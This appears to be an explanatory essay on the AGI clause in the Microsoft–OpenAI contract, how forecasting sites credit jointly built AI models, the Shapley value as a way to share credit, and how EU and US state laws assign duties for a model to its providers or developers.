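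## Microsoft and OpenAI: a contract that turned on who achieves AGI

Unlike SpaceXAI and Cursor, Microsoft and OpenAI stayed separate companies, so they had to agree in writing on who could use OpenAI's technology and for how long. From 2019, some of Microsoft's rights were set to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Until the companies changed the terms in April 2026, large sums depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI and who could declare it.

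### What each company gave

Microsoft began as a supplier, agreeing in 2016 to give OpenAI $50 million worth of computing over three years. By early 2018, its executives doubted that a bigger deal was worth the cost. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, didn't want Microsoft to be Lab B in the hospital puzzle. He complained in an email that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning chips that any other company could have supplied. GeekWire found the email among more than 200 documents, many of them from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

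By 2019 Scott was very worried about Google's lead in training models, and Microsoft agreed that July to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got a commercial licence to its technology. Quartz (2026) lists further investments of $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, thought that if OpenAI succeeded, the Azure cloud business would bring in far more than the investment itself.

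Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board. But it had contributed 85% of the limited partners' money, which gave it a veto over mergers, changes in structure and other major decisions.

### Why the licence stopped at AGI

OpenAI's nonprofit existed to make sure that AGI benefited everyone, but a permanent licence could have given it to one company. In its 2019 announcement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI planned to license only "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft could make money from products developed before AGI, while the nonprofit would decide what to do with AGI itself. OpenAI had warned investors in 2018 that it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

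The 36-page contract became public during Musk's trial in 2026. According to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does, as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI's board would decide when the company had met this definition. Accounts differ on what Microsoft would then have lost. Field (2026) writes in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* that Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's technology, while GeekWire mentions only future models. GeekWire's narrower account fits better with a licence for "pre-AGI" technology.

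### From a board decision to an expert panel

In December 2024 The Information, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors, reported that the two companies had added a financial test for AGI in 2023. Under this test, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the test as an addition to the requirement that AGI outperform people at most work.

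If OpenAI had to earn the $100 billion, it could not declare AGI for many years, since it was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. If its systems only had to be capable of earning that much, someone would have to forecast their profits, and the other side could easily dispute the forecast. Both versions protected the investors, including Microsoft, whose president had told its board in January 2023 to expect a return of $92 billion on a $13 billion investment. But profit is a poor measure of intelligence, because a fairly ordinary system with a billion customers might pass a financial test that a brilliant one with few paying customers failed.

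By July 2025 the two companies were in bitter negotiations, partly because they couldn't agree on what AGI meant. OpenAI's executives believed they were close to declaring AGI, according to Slashdot's *What is AGI?*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Nadella had already dismissed self-proclaimed AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

OpenAI also wanted to restructure its business, and Microsoft could veto that. OpenAI could lose as much as $10 billion if it missed a year-end deadline, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. OpenAI's strongest threat in return was presumably to declare AGI, so both companies had good reasons to settle.

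Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI would still be the one to declare that it had achieved AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft (2025) said that its rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last through 2032 and cover models developed after AGI. Microsoft could also pursue AGI without OpenAI. AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end with AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

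The companies counted models meant only for research or internal use as part of those research methods. After a verified declaration of AGI, OpenAI might therefore have been able to keep its most powerful system from Microsoft by not selling it.

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. They did not publish the definition. The one that became public at the trial came from the 2019 contract, and the companies may have replaced it since.

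### The end of the clause

Two months later, on 27 April, the companies changed the terms again. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Information reported that the total was $38 billion, according to GeekWire.

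Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison, Field and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) all concluded from its phrase about technology progress that the AGI condition was gone. They are almost certainly right about the payments, but the announcement doesn't mention the research methods, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft's access to them still depends on AGI. Field reports that the panel no longer exists, which would leave nobody to verify a declaration of AGI.

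| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 to April 2026 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether OpenAI has achieved AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Nobody has to |
| Microsoft's use of models and products | Ends at AGI, at least for new models | Runs through 2032 | Runs through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | End at AGI | End at AGI | The licence is no longer exclusive |
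| Microsoft's access to research methods | Probably ends at AGI | Ends at AGI or after 2030, whichever comes first | Not announced |
| Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue | Unclear | Ends at AGI | Runs through 2030, up to a cap |

### Who gained from an early, late or missing declaration

The October 2025 terms gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early. If Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue came to $8 billion a year, OpenAI would save $16 billion if the panel verified AGI at the end of 2027 instead of the end of 2029. Microsoft would lose the same amount, but because it owned about 27% of OpenAI, roughly $4.3 billion of the saving would in effect be its own, leaving a net loss of about $11.7 billion. Amazon and other cloud companies would also gain, because OpenAI could let them sell access to its models two years sooner.

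Until OpenAI declared AGI, Microsoft had to stay below certain compute limits if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI itself. An early declaration would lift those limits, but that one benefit was probably small compensation for Microsoft, because the companies had set the limits well above the size of the leading systems of the time.

A late declaration of AGI would have favoured Microsoft, and no declaration at all would have favoured it even more. The October announcement gave no other end date for the revenue share, so OpenAI might have kept paying indefinitely. OpenAI would also have had to keep hosting its APIs, which let other companies build on its models, only on Azure.

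Under the original terms, an early declaration of AGI could have hurt Microsoft much more. The company might have had to run products such as its Copilot assistant on ageing models while OpenAI offered newer ones to competitors. But OpenAI would have risked a lawsuit from its largest investor, which until 2025 was also its exclusive cloud provider. Threatening to declare AGI was probably more useful to OpenAI than declaring it.

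OpenAI stood to save billions by declaring AGI, so even careful scientists would have found such a declaration hard to trust. Microsoft's objections would have been just as suspect. Since April 2026, OpenAI has owed Microsoft the same amount whether or not it declares AGI, though a declaration would still be good publicity.

### What an expert panel could have settled

The panel could have stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI just to save money. Its members might also have studied unreleased models and confidential test results, which outside scientists can't do. If both companies had accepted the verdict, their lawyers would have had a definite date for applying the new terms.

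But the panel had no role until OpenAI declared AGI, and nothing in the October announcement lets Microsoft or the panel itself start a review. The panel was therefore a safeguard against a premature declaration, but it could not keep OpenAI from delaying one.

The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies had not announced the panel's members or its criteria. The February statement also left these out. The companies were to appoint the panel themselves, and each would presumably have preferred experts whose idea of AGI suited its interests. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella showed that they did not share a definition of AGI or a timeline for it.

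The definition in the 2019 contract would not have helped the experts much. Suppose computer work makes up 60% of the economy, and an AI system outperforms people at 80% of that computer work but can't do any physical work. The system outperforms people at 48% of all work, just short of "most". One expert might count all work and reject the declaration, while another might count only computer work and accept it. They could also disagree about whether a system outperforms a person if it does slightly better work at ten times the price.

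OpenAI's own goals would have raised similar difficulties. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and said they would define what that meant when the time came. The Decoder noted that they left it unclear whether such a system would count as AGI. A panel with secret criteria could have given Microsoft and OpenAI an answer, but other scientists could not have checked it.

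The experts would also have had no say over who deserved credit for AGI, because the process, as announced, covered only a declaration by OpenAI. If Microsoft had reached AGI first by having its own staff train OpenAI's models further, it isn't clear that the exclusive rights or the revenue share would have changed.

### Who built the models

In their public statements, both companies attribute the models to OpenAI. The October 2025 announcement calls OpenAI "Microsoft's frontier model partner", and the February statement refers to "OpenAI models and products", though it also mentions that the companies work closely on research and engineering. News organisations generally do the same. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) refers to "the startup's AI models", and Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share* (2026) uses the phrase "ChatGPT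 maker OpenAI". The American Bazaar even counts Microsoft's Copilot among OpenAI's products. A forecasting question that lists the two companies as a single option is therefore unusual.

Nadella has described Microsoft's role in different ways. During the 2023 leadership crisis at OpenAI, he told a magazine that Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability" and was "below them, above them, around them". In court in May 2026, he testified that Microsoft had been "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" to OpenAI. He also said that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to intellectual property but no control over OpenAI, as Redmond Magazine (2026) reported. He had a motive for each account, since in 2023 he wanted to reassure customers and in 2026 Musk was accusing Microsoft of helping OpenAI to betray its charitable purpose. The testimony still seems closer to the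 truth about who did the research, because Altman had described the arrangement in much the same way in a 2020 text message to Musk. He wrote, "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products" (The Verge, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, 2026).

Microsoft deserves more credit than an ordinary supplier, however. Nadella testified that it couldn't afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so its own AI teams went without scarce computing power. He also claimed that no one else had been willing to fund the lab. That is hard to verify, but Amazon and Google had both supplied OpenAI with computing before 2019, so Microsoft was not the only possible source of chips. By 2026 OpenAI was buying computing from several companies. Microsoft therefore has a stronger claim to credit for GPT-4 than for later models, because OpenAI trained GPT-4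 while it relied on a single provider.

Microsoft's control over OpenAI is harder to judge than its share of the credit. OpenAI's board did not consult Microsoft before dismissing Altman in November 2023, and Nadella learned of the decision only minutes before Altman did. But within a weekend Microsoft had prepared a new subsidiary to employ Altman and any staff who followed him, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. Nadella and Scott then gave their opinions on candidates for the new board. Nadella objected to two who had ties to competitors, though he later testified that OpenAI could have ignored him.

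If the staff had moved to Microsoft, much the same researchers could have continued their work on the same kind of chips, using Microsoft's licence to the earlier work. People would probably have called the next model Microsoft's, so OpenAI's claim to be the builder depended heavily on keeping its researchers.

Microsoft has since launched three models of its own, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* Its licence to OpenAI's technology may let it use some of that technology in later models. A future Microsoft model could then draw on OpenAI's work, much as Composer 2 draws on Moonshot's, even if only Microsoft's name is on it.

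## How forecasting questions name the builder of a joint project

Forecasters who bet on which lab will build AGI have to consider who would get the credit, a question over which the expert panel planned by Microsoft and OpenAI would have had no say. On forecasting websites, whoever writes a question also writes its resolution criteria, the rules for judging which answer is correct. If two labs built AGI together, these rules would determine which forecasters had been right.

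### Manifold's rules for collaborations

On Manifold, people bet play money on future events, and their bets set a probability for each answer. One of its questions, *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, has eight options and fairly detailed rules for joint projects. The table lists the options in the creator's order, with their probabilities in early April 2025 (51 traders) and late November 2025 (60 traders).

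| Option | April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI/Microsoft | 31% | 29% |
| DeepMind/Google/Alphabet | 20% | 24% |
| Anthropic | 16% | 12% |
| Meta | 1.2% | 6% |
| xAI or another project led by Elon Musk | 12% | 10% |
| Another specific company | 10% | 10% |
| A government or coalition of governments | 9% | 9% |
| A university, non-profit, independent researcher or a combination of these | 0.9% | 0.7% |

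The question's creator defines human-level AGI as AI that can do almost all human cognitive tasks at least as well as a median professional. One test is whether it can match professionals in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. The AI doesn't need a body. The winner must also be the first to reveal its system publicly, through a demonstration, a peer-reviewed paper or other verifiable evidence. A secret laboratory like MAGIC could therefore build AGI years before anyone else and still lose to a company that revealed its own system first.

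If nobody has built AGI by 2030, the option that has made the most progress wins. The 29% for OpenAI and Microsoft therefore includes both the chance that they will build AGI by then and the chance that they will only be ahead.

Credit for a collaboration or merger goes to the partner that leads the core research. If there is no clear leader, it goes to the partner listed higher among the answer options. Work that a government funds but a private company mainly carries out counts as the company's.

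### Three joint projects under those rules

Suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind merge, and the merged lab reveals AGI a year later. If DeepMind's researchers clearly led the work, the Google option wins, regardless of who funded it. If the two labs contributed about equally, there might well be no clear leader. The OpenAI and Microsoft option would then get all the credit because it is listed first.

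In the creator's example, Meta buys Anthropic. Anthropic would still win if it led the research, even if Meta supplied the money and infrastructure. The outcome is less clear for a smaller company without its own option, because the "another specific company" option excludes subsidiaries of the companies listed above it. If SpaceX bought Cursor and Cursor then led the research on a model, the Musk option would probably win.

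Forethought's proposed treaty body would own its model but pay a company, such as Anthropic, to develop it. The question's government option includes government-led laboratories, but not government-funded work done mainly by a company. If Anthropic were that company, the question would therefore resolve to Anthropic, even though nine governments would have founded the project and voted on when to release the model. MAGIC would count as a coalition of governments because its own scientists would do the work.

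A mixed project would be harder to judge. Suppose the treaty body's scientists chose the architecture and the training methods, while a company's engineers did 80% of the work. The lead-partner rule would favour the governments, because they led the research, and the rule on public funding would favour the company, because it mainly carried the research out. The question's creator would have to choose between them.

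When a university works with a company, the answer depends partly on whether the company funds the research or collaborates on it. If Stanford developed AGI with Google's money, the university option would win. If Google collaborated on the research and nobody clearly led it, Google would win, because the university option comes last and so loses every tie.

This rule would produce a strange result for a project like BLOOM. If nobody clearly led it, the option for a company would take precedence over the one for universities and independent researchers, so Hugging Face would count as the builder even though nobody had formally put it in charge. The Swiss model Apertus would be much easier to classify, since two universities led it.

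### Other questions, other winners

Another Manifold question, *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?*, has nearly the opposite rule for takeovers. If one listed company acquired another, the buyer would get the credit. A trader asked whether OpenAI or Microsoft would win if Microsoft bought OpenAI and then led the race, and the answer was Microsoft. Forecasters could therefore agree about what Anthropic would do after Meta bought it and still have to bet on Anthropic in one question and Meta in the other.

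Under the second question, two companies that merged would share the win in proportion to their valuations at the time. Valuations are fairly easy to look up, but they include a lot that has nothing to do with building the model. If a lab worth $1 trillion merged with a conglomerate worth $4 trillion, the lab would get 20% of the credit even if its researchers had done all the work.

List order is also the final tiebreaker in Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025), a question about a contest in solving visual puzzles. If two models had the same score, the organisers would first compare their cost per task, and the cheaper one would win. This is a sensible way to separate two models, but it doesn't work for two partners that built one model together, because they share both the score and the cost.

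### What Metaculus forecasters expect

Metaculus is another forecasting website, where people submit probabilities instead of buying shares. In mid-November 2025, its question *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) had 61 forecasters, who gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. By 7 June 2026, it had 78 forecasters, who gave Alphabet 33.1%, Anthropic 26.4%, OpenAI 21.6% and "other" 10.5%, according to the figures beside a related Metaculus question, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* Later in 2026, the first question had 98 forecasters.

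Alphabet led on Metaculus in November 2025, and OpenAI led on Manifold ten days later. The two groups may have disagreed about the labs, but the questions also differed. Manifold's option combined OpenAI with Microsoft and put them first in any tie. Its question ends in 2029, while the Metaculus question stays open until the end of 2075. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 should give more weight to labs that don't exist yet.

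A few forecasters have separately considered how likely a joint project is, which neither set of odds shows. In December 2025, 12 traders on *Will any two top AI labs merge by EOY 2027?* gave a 9% chance that any two of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab would merge. A joint venture alone would not necessarily count. A month earlier, 27 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that OpenAI would act on its charter's promise to assist another lab at 1% before 2026 and 12% before 2031. Both groups are small, so their estimates are only a rough guide.

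### Why the answers add up to more than 100%

Metaculus also asks what type of group will develop the first AGI, with a separate yes-or-no question for each type. In December 2024, forecasters on *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* gave a non-profit corporation 10%. The related questions stood at 90% for a for-profit corporation, 10% for a government project and 12% for a nationalised organisation, for a total of 122%. The question about universities, written by a user called MaxR, stood at 4% a couple of months earlier and would raise the total to 126%.

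The total can exceed 100% without error because one group can fit several labels. A nationalised lab could also be part of a government project. A company could build AGI under a government contract, and OpenAI is a business controlled by a nonprofit. Someone who held all four probabilities from December 2024 would expect 1.22 of the four labels to apply on average. If no more than two could apply at once, she would have to put the chance of two applying at 22% or higher.

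But the total can exceed 100% even when the labels don't overlap, because the figures come from a crowd. Metaculus showed the median forecast for at least some of these questions, and medians don't have to sum to 100%. Suppose three forecasters consider three options, exactly one of which can be correct.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
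| Second forecaster | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Third forecaster | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 50% | 150% |

Each forecaster's answers are consistent, but their medians add up to 150%. The Metaculus questions also had different respondents. So it would be wrong to treat the extra 22 points as the crowd's estimate of the chance of a joint project.

Totals came closer to 100% when Metaculus put the types together in one question. *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) is about AI that would change society on a very large scale. In July 2025 its six answers were 76% for-profit, 15% government, 5% non-profit, 5% open-source community, 4% university and 1% other, totalling 106%. Forecasters who see the whole list can more easily notice when their probabilities don't add up to 100%. The list also has no separate entry for nationalised organisations,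 a category that overlaps heavily with government.

Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* is at the other extreme, with 13 answers that add up to 365%. It has only nine traders, who could not collect any winnings if humanity were wiped out. The question resolves to the developer of the system most causally responsible for the extinction, but its creator included a separate clause for a system that has improved itself. As AI systems do more of the research on their successors, it will become harder to say which organisation made the decisive contribution, a difficulty that more hopeful questions will also face.

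### How the rule moves an unchanged forecast

A made-up example shows how much the treatment of a joint project can matter. Labs A, B and C are trying to build AGI, and a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that A and B will merge their efforts. That is much higher than the estimates above, to make the effect easy to see. If A and B don't merge, she gives A a 40% chance of being first, B 30%, C 20% and everyone else 10%. If they do, she gives the joint project 70%, C 20% and everyone else 10%.

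A wins alone in 28% of cases (0.7 × 40%), B wins alone in 21% (0.7 × 30%), and the joint project wins in 21% (0.3 × 70%). How the forecaster should assign the joint project's 21% depends entirely on the resolution criteria.

| How the question treats the joint project | A | B | C | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It counts as "other" | 28% | 21% | 20% | 31% |
| A and B split the credit equally | 38.5% | 31.5% | 20% | 10% |
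| The lead partner wins, with a 60% chance that it is A | 40.6% | 29.4% | 20% | 10% |
| The lab listed first wins, and that is A | 49% | 21% | 20% | 10% |
| The lab listed first wins, and that is B | 28% | 42% | 20% | 10% |

Her beliefs never change, but A's forecast ranges from 28% to 49%. In the first row, "other" is the favourite, so a journalist might report that forecasters expected an outsider to win. Listing B first instead of A makes B the favourite. In the second row, A's figure is its expected share of the credit, not its chance of winning.

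In general, A's forecast is (1 − *m*)*a* + *mjw*, where *m* is the chance of a merger, *a* is A's chance without one, *j* is the joint project's chance if there is one, and *w* is the share of the credit A can expect for a joint win. The criteria can change only *w*, so they can move the forecast by at most *mj*, the chance that a joint project wins.

If *m* were only 9% and *j* were still 70%, the criteria could move A's forecast by 6.3 points, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI and Google on Manifold in November 2025. The effect on that question was probably smaller, because the 9% estimate covers a merger between any two of five labs. But a close race between two possible partners could depend on which one the creator listed first.

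The simplest solution is to make the joint project a separate option. The forecaster would then report A 28%, B 21%, the joint project 21%, C 20% and other 10%. Anyone who preferred another way of sharing the credit could work out the result from those figures, but not from the single figure of 49%.

### Whole and fractional counting

People who rank labs and countries face the same problem after the models exist. They can give every partner one full credit for a joint model (whole counting) or divide one credit among the partners, usually equally (fractional counting).

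Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a public database of AI models in which one entry can name several organisations. Counting the entries that mention each organisation is called whole counting. The 2024 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly report that draws on Epoch's data, applied the same principle to countries. It counted a model for a country if at least one author worked at an institution there, so a model with authors in two countries counted once for each.

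Suppose A builds three models alone, B builds one alone, and B and C build three together.

| | Whole counting | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 2.5 |
| C | 3 | 1.5 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |

B comes first under whole counting, and A under fractional counting. Whole counting is a reasonable way to find out how many models B helped to build, but adding up the column is misleading because it suggests that the three labs produced ten models when there are only seven.

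Whole counting also lets a lab add a partner without losing credit, so a friendly university could join a project in name only. Fractional counting discourages adding partners, because a lab working alone loses half its credit when it takes on one partner. It splits credit equally unless someone chooses other weights. Compute would be a poor weight, as Moonshot's shrinking share of Composer shows.

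### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the value of joint work. He imagined the partners joining the project one at a time. Each partner's added value is the rise in the project's value when that partner joins. That rise depends on who has already joined, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order of joining.

Suppose labs A and B together can build a model worth 60, and all three labs can build one worth 90. Every other group produces nothing. A might have the only good design and B the only large cluster of chips, while C has data that is useful only with the other two. The three labs can join in six different orders.

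| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 40 | 40 | 10 |

The averages add up to 90, the value of the finished model. A more obvious method is to ask how much the project would lose if each lab left. It would lose 90 without A, 90 without B and 30 without C. These losses add up to 210, far more than there is to share. Saying that a product would not exist without a particular partner has the same problem. In the hospital puzzle that was true of all four partners, so it couldn't show that any of them deserved most of the credit. The Shapley value would give each of them, including the government, a quarter.

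The method also accounts for how easily the others could replace a partner. If A needs chips and only B can supply them, A and B each get half. If D can supply them equally well, A gets two-thirds, because it adds all the value unless it joins first. B's share falls to one-sixth, because it adds the value only in the order A, B, D. This fits the view that a supplier of ordinary chips deserves less credit than a supplier nobody could replace.

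But D also gets one-sixth, even if A never buys a chip from it, because the Shapley value measures what partners could contribute. That share makes sense in a negotiation, since D's existence lets A demand better terms from B. It makes much less sense as an account of who built the model, because people usually give credit for what partners actually did. Leaving D out of the calculation would solve that problem, but B's share would return to half, as if A had no alternative to B.

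It would also be very hard to calculate for a real model. Someone would have to know the value of every possible group of partners, including groups that never worked together. Four partners can form 15 groups, and ten can form 1,023. To find out what each group could have built, someone would have to train a separate model for each. The partners could train smaller models with and without each other's data, but a contribution that makes little difference to a small model may matter a lot to a large one.

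The partners would also have to agree on what "value" means. Revenue would favour the partner that brought customers, while a benchmark score might favour the one with the best researchers. If value meant passing a fixed test for AGI, a model that narrowly failed would be worth nothing, and every partner that helped raise it to a pass would look indispensable. Each partner would have a reason to choose the measure that suited it. The Shapley value is therefore more useful for checking whether an agreement between partners is roughly fair than for naming a winner afterwards.

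### Draft resolution criteria

A forecasting question needs simpler rules that a judge can apply using information likely to exist. Suppose the question is "Who will build the first AGI?" and the options are the leading labs, a government or coalition of governments, a joint project, and other. With a suitable definition of AGI, the criteria might be as follows.

1. The builder is the organisation whose staff made most of the main research decisions about the system: its architecture, training data and training methods, and when to stop training. Paying for the work, supplying chips or owning the result does not count.
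2. If two or more organisations agreed to build the system and none of them made most of those decisions, the answer is "joint project".
3. After a merger or takeover, the labs still count separately for any system whose main training run began before the deal closed or within a year afterwards. For later systems, the buyer gets the credit. If neither lab bought the other, the answer is "joint project".
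4. A government or treaty body is the builder only if its own managers directed the people who made those decisions. This includes people on loan from companies. Otherwise the contractor is the builder.
5. If a developer started from another organisation's weights or trained on another model's outputs, the judges test the earlier model with the same tools. If it also meets the definition of AGI, its developer is the builder. If not, the later developer is, unless the two agreed to build the new system together.
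6. The system that counts is the one its developer first submitted to independent testers in the version that passed. If developers submitted two such systems within 30 days of each other, they tie and share the payout equally.
7. Three judges, whom the site names before betting opens, decide by majority six months after the announcement, using public evidence.

Listing each possible partnership as a separate option would be more precise than offering a single "joint project" option, but five labs could form 26 partnerships. Question writers could use follow-up questions to ask which labs would belong to a joint project and who would lead it.

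The one-year period in the third rule is rather arbitrary, since staff from two labs mix gradually and no date will suit every merger, but it stops a company from buying a finished model and winning the question with it. The sixth rule makes it harder for developers to arrange a tie by choosing when to hold a press conference, as the two genome groups did. Two labs could still agree to submit their systems in the same month, but each would have to trust the other not to go first.

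### Grok 4.5 and Composer 2 under the draft

We can test these rules on Grok 4.5 by replacing AGI with a lower standard, such as beating Claude Opus 4.8 on a particular test, and supposing that Grok met it first. SpaceXAI and Cursor introduced Grok before SpaceX was due to complete its purchase of Cursor, so the third rule treats them as separate companies. SpaceXAI's chips don't help its claim. Cursor supplied important data and described the training as joint, but neither company seems to have published who made the main research decisions. The judges would probably choose "joint project".

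Under Manifold's lead-partner rule, the win would probably go to the Musk option, which is listed above "another specific company". "Joint project" seems a fairer description of what the two companies have said, but the judges would choose it mainly for lack of evidence. That could be a serious weakness, because a lab that had contributed very little might oppose publishing the details in the hope that the judges would call the work joint. The question's author could reduce this risk by giving more weight to signed contributor lists, like BLOOM's, than to a company's later statements.

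Composer 2 tests the rule on reused models. Suppose the question was who would first build a model that scored at least 60 on CursorBench. Cursor reported that Composer 2, which it built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, scored 61.3. Moonshot had published Kimi before Cursor started work and had not agreed to build Composer with Cursor, so this wasn't a joint project. The judges would run Kimi on CursorBench with Cursor's tools, which they could do because Kimi's weights are public. If Kimi scored below 60, Cursor would be the builder, whatever Moonshot's share of the compute.

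Moonshot would then get no credit under the draft, even if Cursor had no good alternative to its model. This is a drawback of naming a single winner, and a site could reduce it by recording the base model next to the result. The outcome would also depend on the threshold. If the required score had been 40, Kimi might already have passed, and Moonshot would have won before Cursor had trained anything.

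## Who answers in law for a jointly built AI system

Regulators and courts, like forecasting websites, use written definitions to decide who made a system, but they can hold several organisations responsible for the same system. Regulators need to know who must document a model, test it and report accidents, and they can fine a developer that fails to do so. Courts decide who must compensate the people a model harms. A partner in a joint project can have regulatory duties without owing compensation, or the reverse.

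### Who counts as the provider in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, most duties for a general-purpose model fall on its provider. The provider is the body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A company that commissions a model and releases it as its own is therefore the provider, even if an outside lab did all the research. The definition includes public authorities, so a state-owned lab such as EFAI could be a provider too.

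According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must keep technical records for regulators, explain the model's limits to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

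Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider of a model developed by a consortium is typically the consortium's coordinator, though in some cases it may be the consortium itself, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains. That would probably make Charles University the provider for OpenEuroLLM and the company Domyn the provider for EUROPA. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

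Naming the coordinator gives regulators a single contact, but it also requires the coordinator to describe data and training methods that its partners may prefer to keep secret. A consortium agreement should therefore oblige every partner to hand over its records before the model is released, while the coordinator can still refuse to proceed without those records.

BLOOM would be a harder case. Training it took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each of its 366 billion training tokens, and that is enough for it to count as general-purpose. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. BigScience has no legal entity to assume a provider's obligations, so the Commission might well treat Hugging Face, whose staff managed the programme, as the coordinator.

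### When a company that retrains a model becomes a provider

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Suppose Lab A coordinates a project and releases a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Lab B supplies the compute. Lab A is the provider, but Lab B is not, since it neither released the model nor put its name on it. Lab C, which had no part in the project, later downloads the weights and retrains them with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Lab C becomes the provider of the new version because it used 35% of the original compute, which is more than a third.

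C has to document only its own changes and new training data. But A's model was above the threshold for systemic risk, so C must also meet all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A remains responsible for the original. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the original provider and the modifier may both have to comply.

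The outcome changes if C does the same retraining on A's behalf. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines, explains that later work by or for the original provider counts as part of the same model. A would then be the only provider, and C would have none of these duties. A and C could therefore shift C's duties onto A by contract, without changing the model.

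Secrecy also lowers the threshold at which a modifier becomes a provider. If C doesn't know how much compute A used and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. That is only 17% of what A used, so C becomes a provider with less compute than if it knew A's figure.

Compute is easy to measure but is a crude guide to danger. A developer can strip the safeguards from a published model with far less than 1% of the original compute. Several companies could retrain a model in turn, each using 20% of the original compute, without any of them becoming a provider, even though the last version might have little in common with the first. The rule works better for a case like Composer 2. Cursor used about three times as much compute on it as Moonshot had used on Kimi, so Cursor would clearly be the provider in the EU if Composer counts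 as general-purpose.

### How three American states define a developer

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on the largest models. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), came first. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copy much of its wording.

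| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier developer | A person who trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and who used or intends to use that much | Same as California | A person who trains, or starts training, such a model |
| Are joint ventures and groups acting together a "person"? | The act has no definition of "person" | Yes, if nongovernmental | Yes, if nongovernmental |
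| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in revenue last year, counting affiliates | Same | Same |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | For large developers, from 2028 |

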